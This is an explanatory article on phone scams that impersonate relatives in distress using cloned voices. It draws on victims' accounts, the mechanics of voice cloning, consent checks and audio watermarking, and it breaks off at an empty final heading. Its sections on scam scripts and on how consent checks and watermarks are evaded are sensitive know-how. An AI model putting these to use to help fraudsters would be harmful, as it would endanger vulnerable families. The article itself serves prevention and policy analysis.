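# Scam calls that use cloned voices of family members: evidence, psychology and prevention

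## How a fake family-emergency call works

A family-emergency scam is a fraud in which a caller poses as a relative in urgent trouble, or claims to hold or represent that relative, and demands money before the victim has time to check. The FBI uses the names "distress scam" and "grandparent scam". In a virtual kidnapping, the caller demands a ransom for a relative who has not been kidnapped. The fraud is older than AI, but since about 2023 victims have reported hearing the relative's own voice. Many suspect a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that software generates from a recording of someone to sound like them.

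Deborah Del Mastro, a retired musician in Martinez, California, answered a fake family-emergency call on 14 May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah, and then she heard what sounded like Sarah sobbing. He kept her on the phone for the next five and a half hours, mostly under orders to keep quiet, while she and her husband wired $5,400 to Mexico. Sarah was at work the whole time. Del Mastro described the day in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for a July hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). Her account is detailed enough to show the stages that such calls tend to share.

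### The stages of the call

The caller first needs a target, and Del Mastro does not know why he picked her. Her phone showed a number with her own area code, she told Fox News in *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). Criminals can do this through caller-ID spoofing, which displays a number other than the caller's own. Timing can matter as much as the choice of family. In CNN's *'Mom, these bad men have me'* (2023), the FBI spokesperson Siobhan Johnson advised people not to post about coming trips, because a relative on a plane cannot answer the phone and reveal that the call is fake.

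A clone also needs a recording of the relative. Most people supply one without thinking about it. *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by the security-software company McAfee, includes a seven-country survey in which 53% of adults said they shared their voice online at least once a week. It is harder to say which recording a given caller used. On her fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, Del Mastro writes that she has "no idea how this criminal connected me to my daughter's voice". A caller must get hold of a voice and also know whose mother to ring with it.

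The victim then hears a burst of distress. Before letting Del Mastro hear anything, the man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. This was shrewd because a listener who expects a panic attack has a ready explanation for a voice that sounds strained or strange. She then heard crying and apologies before "they just cut it off", as she told Quigley (2026) in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*.

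At that point the man took over and handled everything that needed conversation. He said Sarah had seen a drug deal, demanded $20,000, threatened to kill or sell her, and gave driving directions. Other callers hand over to a "lawyer" or an "officer". In both cases, the imitation has to hold up only while the relative is on the line. Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice once more, about four hours in, saying very sadly that she was sorry and loved her mother. Then a second, harsher man came on, whom Del Mastro calls "the enforcer".

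The scam depended on isolating Del Mastro. The caller asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak, and got her out of the house so fast that she could only mouth to her husband that someone had kidnapped her daughter. He told her to keep her phone charged, warning that she would not see Sarah again if they lost touch, and to leave the line open inside shops so that he could listen. Her husband might have stopped the scam when he joined her after she locked her keys in the car, but he too had to stay silent on the open line, and he sent more than half of the money. Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, said she is usually very good in a crisis (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*).

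The couple sent four payments of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200. After the first, the man claimed there was a problem with the transfer and she would have to send it again. Near the end he asked for another $2,000 and settled for the $1,200 the couple still had. Someone in Mexico could collect each sum in cash, some of it within ten minutes, so the couple learned the truth too late to cancel any of the payments.

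Once the money was gone, the caller said he had released Sarah at the entrance of a Walmart and told her mother to phone her. Sarah was at work and answered quietly. Martinez police opened an investigation. The evidence that the voice was cloned is that Del Mastro recognized it twice, so Leib's report for ABC News describes the cloning only as "suspected".

### Older scripts, newer voices

None of these stages depends on AI. McAfee describes the cloned-voice call as an update of the "Hi Mom" or "Grandparent" scam, in which a stranger poses as a child or grandchild who needs money, and CNN notes that fake kidnappers have played generic recordings of people screaming. Even a stranger's voice can seem plausible to a frightened parent. In a 2022 podcast from AARP, the American organisation for older people, Sheratan Johnson recalled hearing something like "Mommy, Mom" before a man threatened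 to mutilate her child. She thought the voice could have been one of her children's but was not sure. Her story is a reason for caution about the later ones, because it shows that shock and a single word can make a listener think she might recognise a voice.

In February 2020, Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a call from what sounded like his son Brett, crying. The caller said that he had hit a pregnant woman's car, might have a broken nose and was under arrest. Schildhorn had no doubt that it was his son. A supposed public defender rang next, and a supposed court confirmed the case number and bail. The amount demanded came down to $9,000, payable at what turned out to be bitcoin kiosks. Schildhorn had a chance to think only when the calls stopped as he drove to the bank. He rang his daughter-in-law, and soon his son was on a video call, unhurt, before any money had been lost.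 In his *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2023), Schildhorn said that the voice had his son's exact cadence and that AI was "the only conclusion I can come up with".

The first cloned-voice case to become widely known came three years later. On 20 January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano was outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, while her 15-year-old daughter Brianna was away training for a ski race. She got a call from an unknown number and answered on the final ring because, Courthouse News reported, such calls can come from a hospital. She heard sobbing and a scream of "Mom! I messed up!", then a man who threatened to drug the girl and leave her in Mexico. He demanded $1 million, then lowered it to $50,000. DeStefano ran into the studio, where another mother called 911. The dispatcher immediately recognised a common hoax, but DeStefano was not persuaded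 because the crying sounded exactly like her daughter's. The ordeal ended after about four minutes, before she had paid anything, when someone handed her a phone with Brianna on the other end, safe in bed.

In June 2023 DeStefano testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). The official witness list describes her as a "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", but when CNN reported the case that April, law enforcement had not verified any use of AI and the FBI had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that as far as he knew, the software then available could not imitate a terrified child's voice, though he would not rule it out.

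Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 in July 2025. According to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, she heard a hysterical voice that sounded like her daughter's describe a car accident involving a pregnant woman. Someone posing as a public defender then asked for bail in cash, which a courier collected from the house. The callers later demanded another $30,000, which Brightwell did not send. FOX 13 reported that the call came from a different number, supposedly because the authorities had taken the daughter's phone, but in WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the number looked like her daughter's. Brightwell believes the callers cloned the voice, perhaps from social-media videos, but detectives had not publicly confirmed this.

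Her story closely matches Schildhorn's from five years earlier, including the pregnant woman, the missing phone and the public defender. Scammers evidently have little need to revise the script, and a cloned voice, if they used one, changed only the opening. In all four calls, from Schildhorn's to Del Mastro's, the evidence of cloning is that a shocked parent was certain they recognized the voice. Establishing whether it was cloned would take a recording of the call or the files on the caller's computer.

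### How software copies a voice

Voice cloning in these calls is technically plausible. A cloning model computes a numerical description of the speaker from a sample, then uses that description and a written text to generate new speech. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version, developed at Google, with three parts. The first, a speaker encoder, learned to verify who was speaking from recordings of thousands of people. To do that, it had to reduce each clip to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers representing features that stay fairly constant for one person and differ between people. A second network used the text and the embedding to produce a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. The third part turned the spectrogram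 into sound. A few seconds of speech were enough to imitate a speaker, even one who was not in the training data.

The list of numbers is short. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from November 2026 that uses 192 numbers. Its developers trained it with reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) presents a system that turns a recording of any length into a fixed-length list, needs no transcript, and can make the voice speak another language.

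What makes the length of the sample so flexible is a weighted average. In the version that *Zero-VC* (2026) sets out, the software divides the recording into *L* short frames, computes a list of numbers *h* for each frame, and combines the lists with weights *α* that add up to one:

*c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*_L*h*_L

The description *c* is the same size whether the sample has thirty frames or thirty thousand, so the model can compute it from a short sample. In training, the model learns to give the most weight to the frames that best distinguish the speaker. A longer sample should still help because it contains more of those frames.

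Such a description mainly captures timbre, the colour of a voice that persists from one sentence to the next. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* explains that some models can also use the raw sample, which carries the rhythm and melody of the speech and even the recording conditions. This can both help and hinder a criminal. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* that cloning systems usually keep the sample's manner of speaking. A clip from a cheerful holiday video would therefore tend to produce a cheerful clone, whatever the words. Their training method, from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes the delivery follow the text.

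Crying was hard to synthesize in 2023. McAfee's testers found that some tools struggled to convey emotion accurately, which agrees with Farid's doubt about the DeStefano call. That doubt is weaker now. In *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control*, Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026) added non-verbal sounds to synthetic speech, which made it slightly less natural, and reached a recognition rate of 98.3% for sadness and 82.7% for fear. Those rates don't show whether the voice would pass for a particular person. Sustained crying is still difficult. In *NVV-SuperBench*, Xue, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 speech systems on sounds from gasps to wails and found that long emotional sounds remained a bottleneck. They also listed the sounds that eight systems can produce on command, and crying was on the list for only two.

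### Prepared clips and live conversion

Criminals could use voice-cloning software to prepare a clip and play it during the call, or they could talk normally while live voice conversion gives their speech the relative's timbre. Live conversion no longer needs special equipment. The converter in *MeanVC* (2025) handles speech in 160-millisecond chunks and takes about 52 milliseconds to process each one on a single core of a server processor, for a total delay of roughly a fifth of a second. *Zero-VC* converts each piece of speech without waiting for the next one.

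Del Mastro's caller appears to have used prepared clips. The voice came on twice, hours apart, and said very little. Del Mastro writes that the second time, the man dictated what she could say to "her daughter", and a recording can pass for a live reply when the victim's words are fixed in advance. DeStefano shouted that she wanted to talk to her daughter, but the caller would not allow it. Schildhorn's call fits this explanation less well because the voice answered him. When he promised to ring back, it told him that he couldn't because they had taken the phone. The caller might have prepared that line, since a promise to ring back is predictable. The voice might also have been an ordinary impostor sobbing into the phone, which was probably simpler in early 2020 than converting a voice live.

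A short clip of crying is much easier to fake with a cloned voice than a conversation is. Criminals can generate the clip repeatedly beforehand and use the best attempt. To answer a question in the cloned voice, they have to generate a reply while the victim waits. McAfee recommends asking pointed questions partly because this pause may sound unnatural.

Crying also makes it harder for a parent to compare the caller's voice with their child's. In *Flexible voices*, a review of the research, Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) concluded that listeners have trouble matching one person's voice across different kinds of sound because emotion alters its pitch and timing so much. In one experiment, people sorted 30 clips of about three seconds each from a television show they had never seen, and heard between four and nine speakers when there were two. Most sorting errors came from taking one person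 for several. In another experiment, listeners matching voices across sounds such as laughs and vowels did no better than chance in some conditions. Familiarity with the speaker helps only partly. A real daughter in a panic may therefore not sound like herself either, so a mother who notices something odd has little reason to conclude that the voice is fake. Some cues to identity do survive, since listeners in the experiment reported in *Do human screams permit individual recognition?* told screamers apart at rates above chance.

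### Three seconds and 85%

News reports often state that a voice clone needs only three seconds of audio and matches the original by 85%. Arshad (2026) repeated both figures in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, published in Fortune in October 2026. The figures come from a McAfee test in spring 2023, in which the company's researchers gave a free tool three to four seconds of one colleague's voice and put the result at "an estimated 85%" match. *Artificial Imposters*, the McAfee blog post that Fortune links to, gives the length of audio as "just three seconds".

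The 85% match is the McAfee researchers' own rating. They counted a likeness below 60% as low, 60 to 85% as medium, and 85% or more as high, so the figure is on the border between medium and high. They considered likeness along with signs of authenticity such as natural pace and the sound of breathing. McAfee doesn't mention testing the clone on outside listeners or the speaker's relatives, or over a telephone line, so the 85% doesn't measure how many people the clone would fool or how often a scam would succeed. The same team estimated a 95% match after more work on the model, and found that distinctive voices, with an unusual pace or rhythm, were harder to copy.

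Speech researchers use repeatable tests to measure how closely a cloned voice resembles the real one. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports a test on 674 pairings of a speaker with a text, covering 30 speakers and scored by three independent speaker-verification networks. Each network represents the real voice and the clone as vectors, called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. This allows a fair comparison between systems, but a parent may listen for things that the software does not measure.

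McAfee's three-second figure is better supported than its 85% figure. Google's system already worked from "only seconds" of speech in 2018, and the reference clips for ZONOS3-Mini were as short as one second. Farid was more conservative in 2023, saying that a reasonably good clone took less than a minute of audio and attributing the claim of a few seconds to others. The three-second figure is a fair measure of how little audio a tool will accept, but it doesn't measure how convincing the clone would be to someone who has known the speaker for 37 years.

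### Four views on prevention

Proposals for stopping these calls differ mainly in which stage of the scam they target. Some would require developers of cloning tools to verify, with a technical test and not just a ticked box, that the person whose voice a customer wants to clone has agreed. Others would require synthetic speech to carry a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can recognise, and phone networks to verify where each call comes from. A third group would impose a legal duty on AI companies and phone carriers to act against the fraud that their products and networks make possible, with penalties if they fail. Other proposals rely on families and banks. Relatives would agree in advance on a safe word to prove identity in an emergency, and banks would delay suspicious payments long enough for someone to call the relative who is supposedly in trouble.

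## The case for restricting voice-cloning tools

Deborah Del Mastro had to judge a voice while frightened, hurried and forbidden to speak. A company that sells voice cloning is much better placed to stop the fraud. It has the customer's account details and the recording they want to copy, and nobody is threatening its staff while they decide. Refusing one customer also protects every family that customer might have called with the clone, who would otherwise each have to detect the fake alone.

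The Consumer Federation of America argued in its *Draft Complaint* (2026) against the voice company Speechify that the people whose voices criminals copy are rarely the company's customers. They have no account settings to change and no chance to object, just as Sarah Del Mastro had no say if someone did clone her voice.

### The Consumer Reports assessment

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of the checks made by six voice-cloning companies, announcing the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings with each company's product, as an ordinary customer would. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs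 charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI $1, while the other four products were free. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

Of the other two products, Resemble AI required a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but the researchers easily got round this. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without another cloning service. Consumer Reports counted four products without basic safeguards, while NBC also included Resemble AI and reported five whose safeguards were easy to bypass.

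Six products are a small sample, and some of the companies did not answer the researchers' questions. The test also measured only how easily a stranger could make a clone, not whether the clone would fool a relative or whether criminals use these products.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists Consumer Reports' recommendations for voice-cloning companies. Companies should have each speaker record a unique consent statement, collect credit-card details, verify who their customers are, watermark the audio and filter out harmful scripts. They should also consider cloning voices under supervision instead of selling a do-it-yourself tool. Consumer Reports also wanted companies to keep as little data as possible, which conflicts with storing proof of consent, because those records contain named recordings of real people's voices that a scammer could use.

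Speechify has since tightened the consent rules for its developer interface, which lets other companies' software use its voices. To clone a voice, developers previously had to send only the speaker's name and email address. In August 2026 Speechify announced that it would end this, and on 23 September it began refusing all cloning requests that did not include a recording of the speaker agreeing. It gave less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning "a safety liability", according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Voices that customers had already cloned still work.

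In July 2026, UCLA law students prepared the Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify's consumer products. In their tests, Speechify Studio asked the user to read a script but did not check that the words matched. It also accepted a typical grandparent-scam script, about a car accident and $5,000 bail, without any warning. The September change covers the developer interface, so it does not address the complaint.

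Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports it already screened customers and used a "voice captcha", a test in which software compares the customer's speech with the uploaded audio. It is unclear how widely the company applies this test. One ElevenLabs page describes a verification step for both its quick "instant" clones and its more careful "professional" ones. However, ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* has users confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice, and its *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* mentions the captcha as a requirement for professional clones. This matters because a scammer who needs a few seconds of sobbing has little use for a professional clone. Fora Soft (2026) put the price of a plan with instant cloning at $6 a month in November 2026.

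### How a consent check works

Speechify's consent check begins when the developer sends the speaker's full name and receives a phrase. The phrase works only once and soon expires, so an old recording of the speaker is unlikely to contain it. The speaker reads the phrase aloud. Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words, then compares the voice with the sample the developer wants to clone. If the words or the voice don't match, or there is too little speech to judge, Speechify refuses to make the clone. Otherwise it makes the clone and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

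Checks need to compare voices as well as words. According to Speechify's API changelog, the new process at first checked only what the speaker said, so an account holder could read the phrase on someone else's behalf. Speechify later closed this gap by comparing the voices too.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, offers a neater design in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes a new sentence of consent and a second sentence with varied sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and the software clones the voice from that recording, so the consent and the sample must come from the same person.

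When the sample is a separate recording, the software has to measure how alike the two voices are. It can compare their embeddings using the same cosine score that researchers use to rate clones, and accept the speaker if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Two recordings of one person never match perfectly, so raising the threshold to keep out impostors also means rejecting more genuine speakers. Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a rate of 0.39% for a strong system on a standard benchmark.

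Suppose a company receives 100,000 cloning requests in a month, 99,000 from genuine speakers and 1,000 from impostors who read the phrase in their own voices. The middle row below uses the benchmark rate, and the other two use illustrative rates.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine speakers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2% of 1,000 = 20 | 0.1% of 99,000 = 99 |
| Equal error rates | 0.39% of 1,000 ≈ 4 | 0.39% of 99,000 ≈ 386 |
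| Stricter | 0.1% of 1,000 = 1 | 2% of 99,000 = 1,980 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the stricter one stops three more impostors and turns away about 1,600 more genuine speakers. That may still be worthwhile, because most genuine speakers can record the phrase again, while a family that has wired its savings abroad will probably never recover the money.

### Why a matching voice does not prove identity

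Real error rates would probably be higher than the benchmark's. Yang and colleagues reviewed research on speaker recognition going back to 1943 and found no support for the idea that everyone has a "voiceprint", a stable and unique vocal mark. Emotion, illness, tiredness and age all change a person's voice, and different people's voices overlap. An embedding also reflects the words spoken, the microphone and the phone line. Systems make more errors with shouted speech and recordings of only a few seconds. If the equal error rate rose to 5%, the company in the example would accept 50 impostors and refuse 4,950 genuine speakers.

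Impressive accuracy figures have misled people before. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta reported that examiners who compared printed spectrograms of a few words identified the speaker correctly 99.65% of the time. In a later study at Michigan State University, 29 examiners made almost 35,000 comparisons. Under conditions meant to resemble police work, they wrongly matched two different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly attributed recordings of one speaker to different people about 13% of the time.

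Yang and colleagues recommend treating a comparison as evidence with a certain strength. Forensic experts express this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

A ratio of 100 means that the similarities and differences between the recordings are 100 times as probable if one person made both as if two people did. The probability that one person made both also depends on how likely that was before the recordings were compared, so it is not necessarily 99%.

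Cloning adds a third possibility, that software produced one recording by copying the speaker in the other. A good clone scores highly because it resembles the speaker's voice, as a genuine recording does, so the score cannot distinguish between them. Suppose that half of the 1,000 impostors in the example used another cloning tool to produce the consent phrase, and that the comparison failed to detect the clones. About 500 impostors would get through instead of four. Raising the threshold would stop few of them and would reject more genuine customers with colds.

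Hugging Face acknowledges this weakness and suggests looking for evidence that the audio came directly from a microphone. According to *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*, by the avatar company D-ID, the speaker reads a changing passcode on a webcam, and the software compares their face and voice with the footage the customer wants to use. D-ID can do this because its customers supply video, but a voice-cloning company usually has no picture to compare. ElevenLabs accepts that its verification shows only that the person making the request was present and took part, and cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to them.

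A consent check works best against someone who has no other cloning tool. Each company that adopts a check makes other companies' checks harder to get around, which is a reason to require checks across the industry.

### Withholding, screening and tracing

Some developers have gone further and withheld a model from the public. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, but gave access only to a small group of partners. A few months later Microsoft presented VALL-E 2 as a research project that it had no plans to turn into a product.

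Both OpenAI and Microsoft have nevertheless released voice tools. OpenAI now makes voices from recordings for eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team. The speaker reads a standard consent phrase, the sample must come from the same person, and each organisation can create at most 20 such voices. A standard phrase is a weaker safeguard than one that changes every time, so much of the protection comes from OpenAI's choice of customers. Microsoft released an open speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and removed the code within weeks, saying that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended. Anyone who had already downloaded it could keep a copy.

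OpenAI also lets any customer of its developer service create a voice from a written description. It forbids imitations of named people and does not allow children's voices, but the customer needs no recording or consent. Restrictions on cloning do not cover this kind of tool. This gap matters because a voice need not be an exact copy to frighten a parent, as Sheratan Johnson's call suggests.

Companies can also find out more about their customers. In early 2023, people on the message board 4chan used ElevenLabs' new service to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The company said it could trace any clip to an account and was considering payment details, full identity checks or manual approval of each clone, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. Two years later, Consumer Reports could still make a clone there by paying $5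 and ticking a box. A payment card does at least link an account to more than an email address, although the card may be stolen.

Tracing is of limited use against family-emergency scams because it requires a recording of the fake voice, which few victims have. It may also lead only to a false name. Speechify has added an optional identifier that lets a business link each request to one of its users, so Speechify can block one abuser without cutting off the whole business. Speechify also refuses voice-cloning requests from certain jurisdictions, which it identifies by IP address.

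ElevenLabs blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes a journalist's test in which the block did not work reliably. Even a perfect block on listed voices would not protect private individuals such as Brianna DeStefano or Brett Schildhorn, because a company cannot list every family member a scammer might imitate.

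Script filters suit this crime better because the same stories about bail and car accidents recur from year to year. But in live voice conversion the caller talks without submitting a script, so the company would have to transcribe and judge the speech as it happened. A short apology between sobs could also come from a radio play, so a filter strict enough to catch it would block many legitimate drama scripts.

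### Who else needs a cloned voice

Many people use voice cloning for honest purposes. Narrators use it to correct an audiobook without returning to the studio, and film companies use it to dub an actor into another language. For most of them, a consent check that involves reading a sentence aloud would add only about a minute, which is a weak argument against requiring one.

Consent checks are a greater burden for people who are losing their speech. Someone with a disease such as motor neurone disease can "bank" their voice by recording it while it is still clear, then later use a device that speaks in a copy of it. A person who starts too late may have only old family videos to work from. They may no longer be able to read a consent phrase aloud, or their voice may have changed too much to match the videos. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* rules out permission relayed by somebody else,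 so a husband or wife cannot read the phrase for them.

Yang and colleagues describe research in which some speakers remained difficult to recognise across several generations of software, so the refusals in the example above would affect some people more than others. A company could handle these cases by having an employee confirm consent with the person and their speech therapist. This would cost money, but there should be few enough cases for it to be practical. It would also be safer than a general exemption for medical use, which anyone could claim by ticking a box.

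### Open-weight models

The main objection to all these restrictions is that criminals can avoid the companies altogether by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, an open-weight speech system that supports ten languages and can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Chatterbox, which Hugging Face used in its consent demonstration, is also open-weight. It was developed by Resemble AI, one of the two companies in the Consumer Reports assessment that had done more than offer a box to tick.

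Hugging Face's demonstration also shows the limits of building a check into open software. The consent check is separate code that runs before the cloning model. It helps an honest business obtain and record permission, but someone with their own copy of the model doesn't have to use it. A developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Hardware is not much of a barrier either, since the live converter in *MeanVC* runs on a single processor core.

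Grace Gedye, the policy analyst behind the Consumer Reports assessment, accepted that open-source software complicates matters but told Claburn that it was still worth pressing American companies to do more. Her position is reasonable if many offenders take the easiest route. A website that clones voices for $5 takes almost no effort to use, while someone using an open-weight model has to install it, get it working and fix it when it fails.

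Two well-known cases of misuse support her. Open cloning software already existed, but the 4chan users in 2023 chose a commercial website, as did whoever made the fake voice of President Biden used in calls to voters in January 2024. The consultant behind the Biden calls later received a $6 million fine. But neither case involved a family-emergency scam. A prankster or a political consultant may need a fake voice only once, while a gang that makes scam calls for a living can spread the effort of setting up open software over hundreds of victims, and one technically skilled member can prepare clips for everyone else.

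### Which tools criminals use

The disagreement depends largely on two numbers. Let *h* be the share of cloned-voice scam calls for which the criminals use a company's service, and let *d* be the share of those calls that would go ahead with another tool if every such company had an effective check. The share of cloned-voice calls that the checks would prevent is then

*h* × (1 − *d*)

If criminals use commercial services for 80% of these calls and would switch tools for half of those, the checks would prevent 40% of the calls. If they use commercial services for only 20% and would switch tools for 90% of those, the checks would prevent 2%. Some callers who gave up cloning would go back to having an impostor cry and pretend to be the relative, so the total number of scam calls would fall by less than the number that use cloned voices.

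There is little research on how often phone scammers use AI, NBC Miami noted, let alone on which tools they choose. The best evidence would come from computers that police seize from scammers, because the files and browsing history should show how they made the voices. Voice-cloning companies could also compare the accounts they close for fraud with the dates and relatives' names in police reports. If a victim recorded the call, testing for the companies' watermarks might identify the service that produced the voice, but finding none would not prove that the caller used an open-weight model.

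Investigators could use Speechify's deadline to estimate *d*. They could identify scam clips made through its developer interface before 23 September 2026 and check whether the same offenders later moved to a competitor, switched to an open-weight model or stopped using clones. They would need records from both the company and the police, and enough confirmed cases to detect a change.

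## The case for marking synthetic speech and authenticating calls

A criminal who gets past a consent check still has to play the cloned voice over the phone, which gives software another chance to detect it. A phone or network could check each call for signs that the voice is synthetic or the displayed number is false. A warning on Deborah Del Mastro's screen could have alerted her without her having to speak, compare two voices or think clearly.

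A provenance signal is machine-readable evidence of where a recording or call came from. It can protect people even when they are frightened or have never heard of voice cloning. However, an ordinary phone call destroys or omits much of this evidence.

### How a watermark works

A speech watermark is a second, very faint sound that software adds to the first. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a system developed largely at Meta that later researchers often use for comparison. It consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator, takes a speech waveform *s* and computes a faint waveform *δ* of the same length. The marked speech is simply the sum:

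marked speech = *s* + *δ*

The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each of the 16,000 points in each second of audio. Software averages those estimates over the clip and reports a watermark if the average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

The two networks learn together. Training penalises the generator for making *δ* audible and the detector for missing it or detecting it in unmarked speech. The generator can hide more of the mark under loud speech, because people don't hear a faint sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and frequencies. The researchers also replaced random stretches of marked speech with silence or unmarked speech to teach the detector where a mark begins and ends. They added noise, echo and filtering so that the mark would survive them.

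AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. Its 65,536 possible values are enough to identify the company or model version, but not to give every customer of a large service a separate number. When there were 10,000 possible versions, the software identified the right one for 56% of clips.

In the main test, on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips, the detector made no errors on unaltered audio or after MP3 compression. Across all conditions, it found 98% of the marked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of the unmarked ones, and nearly all the false alarms came from one kind of filter. These figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work on a phone, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each alteration separately. A phone would have to use one threshold without knowing how the audio had been altered.

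AudioSeal can locate a mark within a recording, which is useful against these scams because the supposed relative may speak for only a few seconds, while the rest of the call is a man talking in his natural voice. When one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the detector identified almost exactly that second.

### What happens to the mark on the way

Independent tests have produced less favorable results. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rebuilt nine watermarking systems and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 variations. No system withstood every distortion. AudioSeal was among the best, often keeping more than 80% of its message through noise and MP3 compression, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But one simple alteration reduced all nine systems to close to the level of guessing while leaving the speech sounding good.

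The team also played marked clips through a laptop's loudspeaker and re-recorded them from half a metre away. Seven of the nine systems lost their messages. The test used only five clips per system, but a caller who plays a prepared clip beside his phone does much the same thing, and could remove a watermark without knowing it was there.

Newer ways of compressing speech are harder for watermarks to survive. A neural codec reduces speech to a compact code, and a second network generates new speech from that code at the other end. The new speech can sound right without containing the watermark's faint extra waveform. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing watermarks fail under these codecs and under software that removes background noise, both of which are routine in transmission.

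*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a test in which watermarked speech was passed through neural codecs eight times, which is harsher than a typical call. After one of these codecs, AudioSeal's detector barely distinguished marked clips from unmarked ones, finding a mark in 82.3% of the former and 75.3% of the latter. The paper's own watermark was detectable in 80.7% of clips after eight passes through a different codec.

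Some of this weakness comes from how developers train watermarks. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that training with two low-bitrate neural codecs produced watermarks with promising resistance to codecs not used in training. Chernin and Fetaya also improved robustness, partly by adding an error-correcting code, which lets software reconstruct a message from damaged bits.

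A warning also has to come quickly, because it is of little use after the victim has sent the money. *CallShield* (2026) argues that AudioSeal and similar systems are unsuited to live calls at low bitrates, partly because AudioSeal works on one-second clips. CallShield hides its message in 40-millisecond pieces of audio. The criticism about delay may be out of date, because AudioSeal now has a streaming version, but compression still causes problems for AudioSeal.

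Even a watermark that survives the call needs a detector at the receiving end, and San Roman and colleagues advise developers to keep the detector secret. In their tests, simulated attackers who could examine the detector defeated it far more often without spoiling the speech. A detector installed on millions of phones would be hard to keep secret, but the alternative is to send the audio of private calls to a company's server for checking.

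The phone would also have to check for the right mark. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that the official list for one provenance standard contained 44 watermarking methods in September 2026. EU law now requires companies to mark synthetic speech but doesn't specify a method.

### What a missing watermark means

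Suppose the watermark survives and the phone can read it. Finding one is then good evidence that the speech is synthetic, but finding none is poor evidence that it is real. The likelihood ratio used earlier for comparing voices shows how large the difference is. Let *m* be the share of scammers' clones that carry a readable mark, and *f* the share of natural speech in which the detector wrongly finds one:

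LR if the phone finds a mark = *m* / *f*

LR if it finds none = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

If half of the clones carry a readable mark and the detector is wrong about one natural voice in 10,000, finding a mark multiplies the odds that the voice is synthetic by 5,000, while finding none only halves them. A missing mark would be reassuring only if nearly every cloning tool that criminals use added one, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls whether it does. A scam call from an impostor who sobs into the phone without using a cloned voice also carries no watermark.

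A phone should never show "no watermark found" as good news, because a frightened parent could easily read it as confirmation that the caller is really their child.

A watermark also doesn't show whether a call is fraudulent. Someone with motor neurone disease who rings home using a banked copy of their own voice would set off the same alert as a scammer's cloned clip. Watermarks can be forged, too. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) cites attacks that replaced a genuine watermark with a forged one nearly every time.

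### Signed records and the missing file

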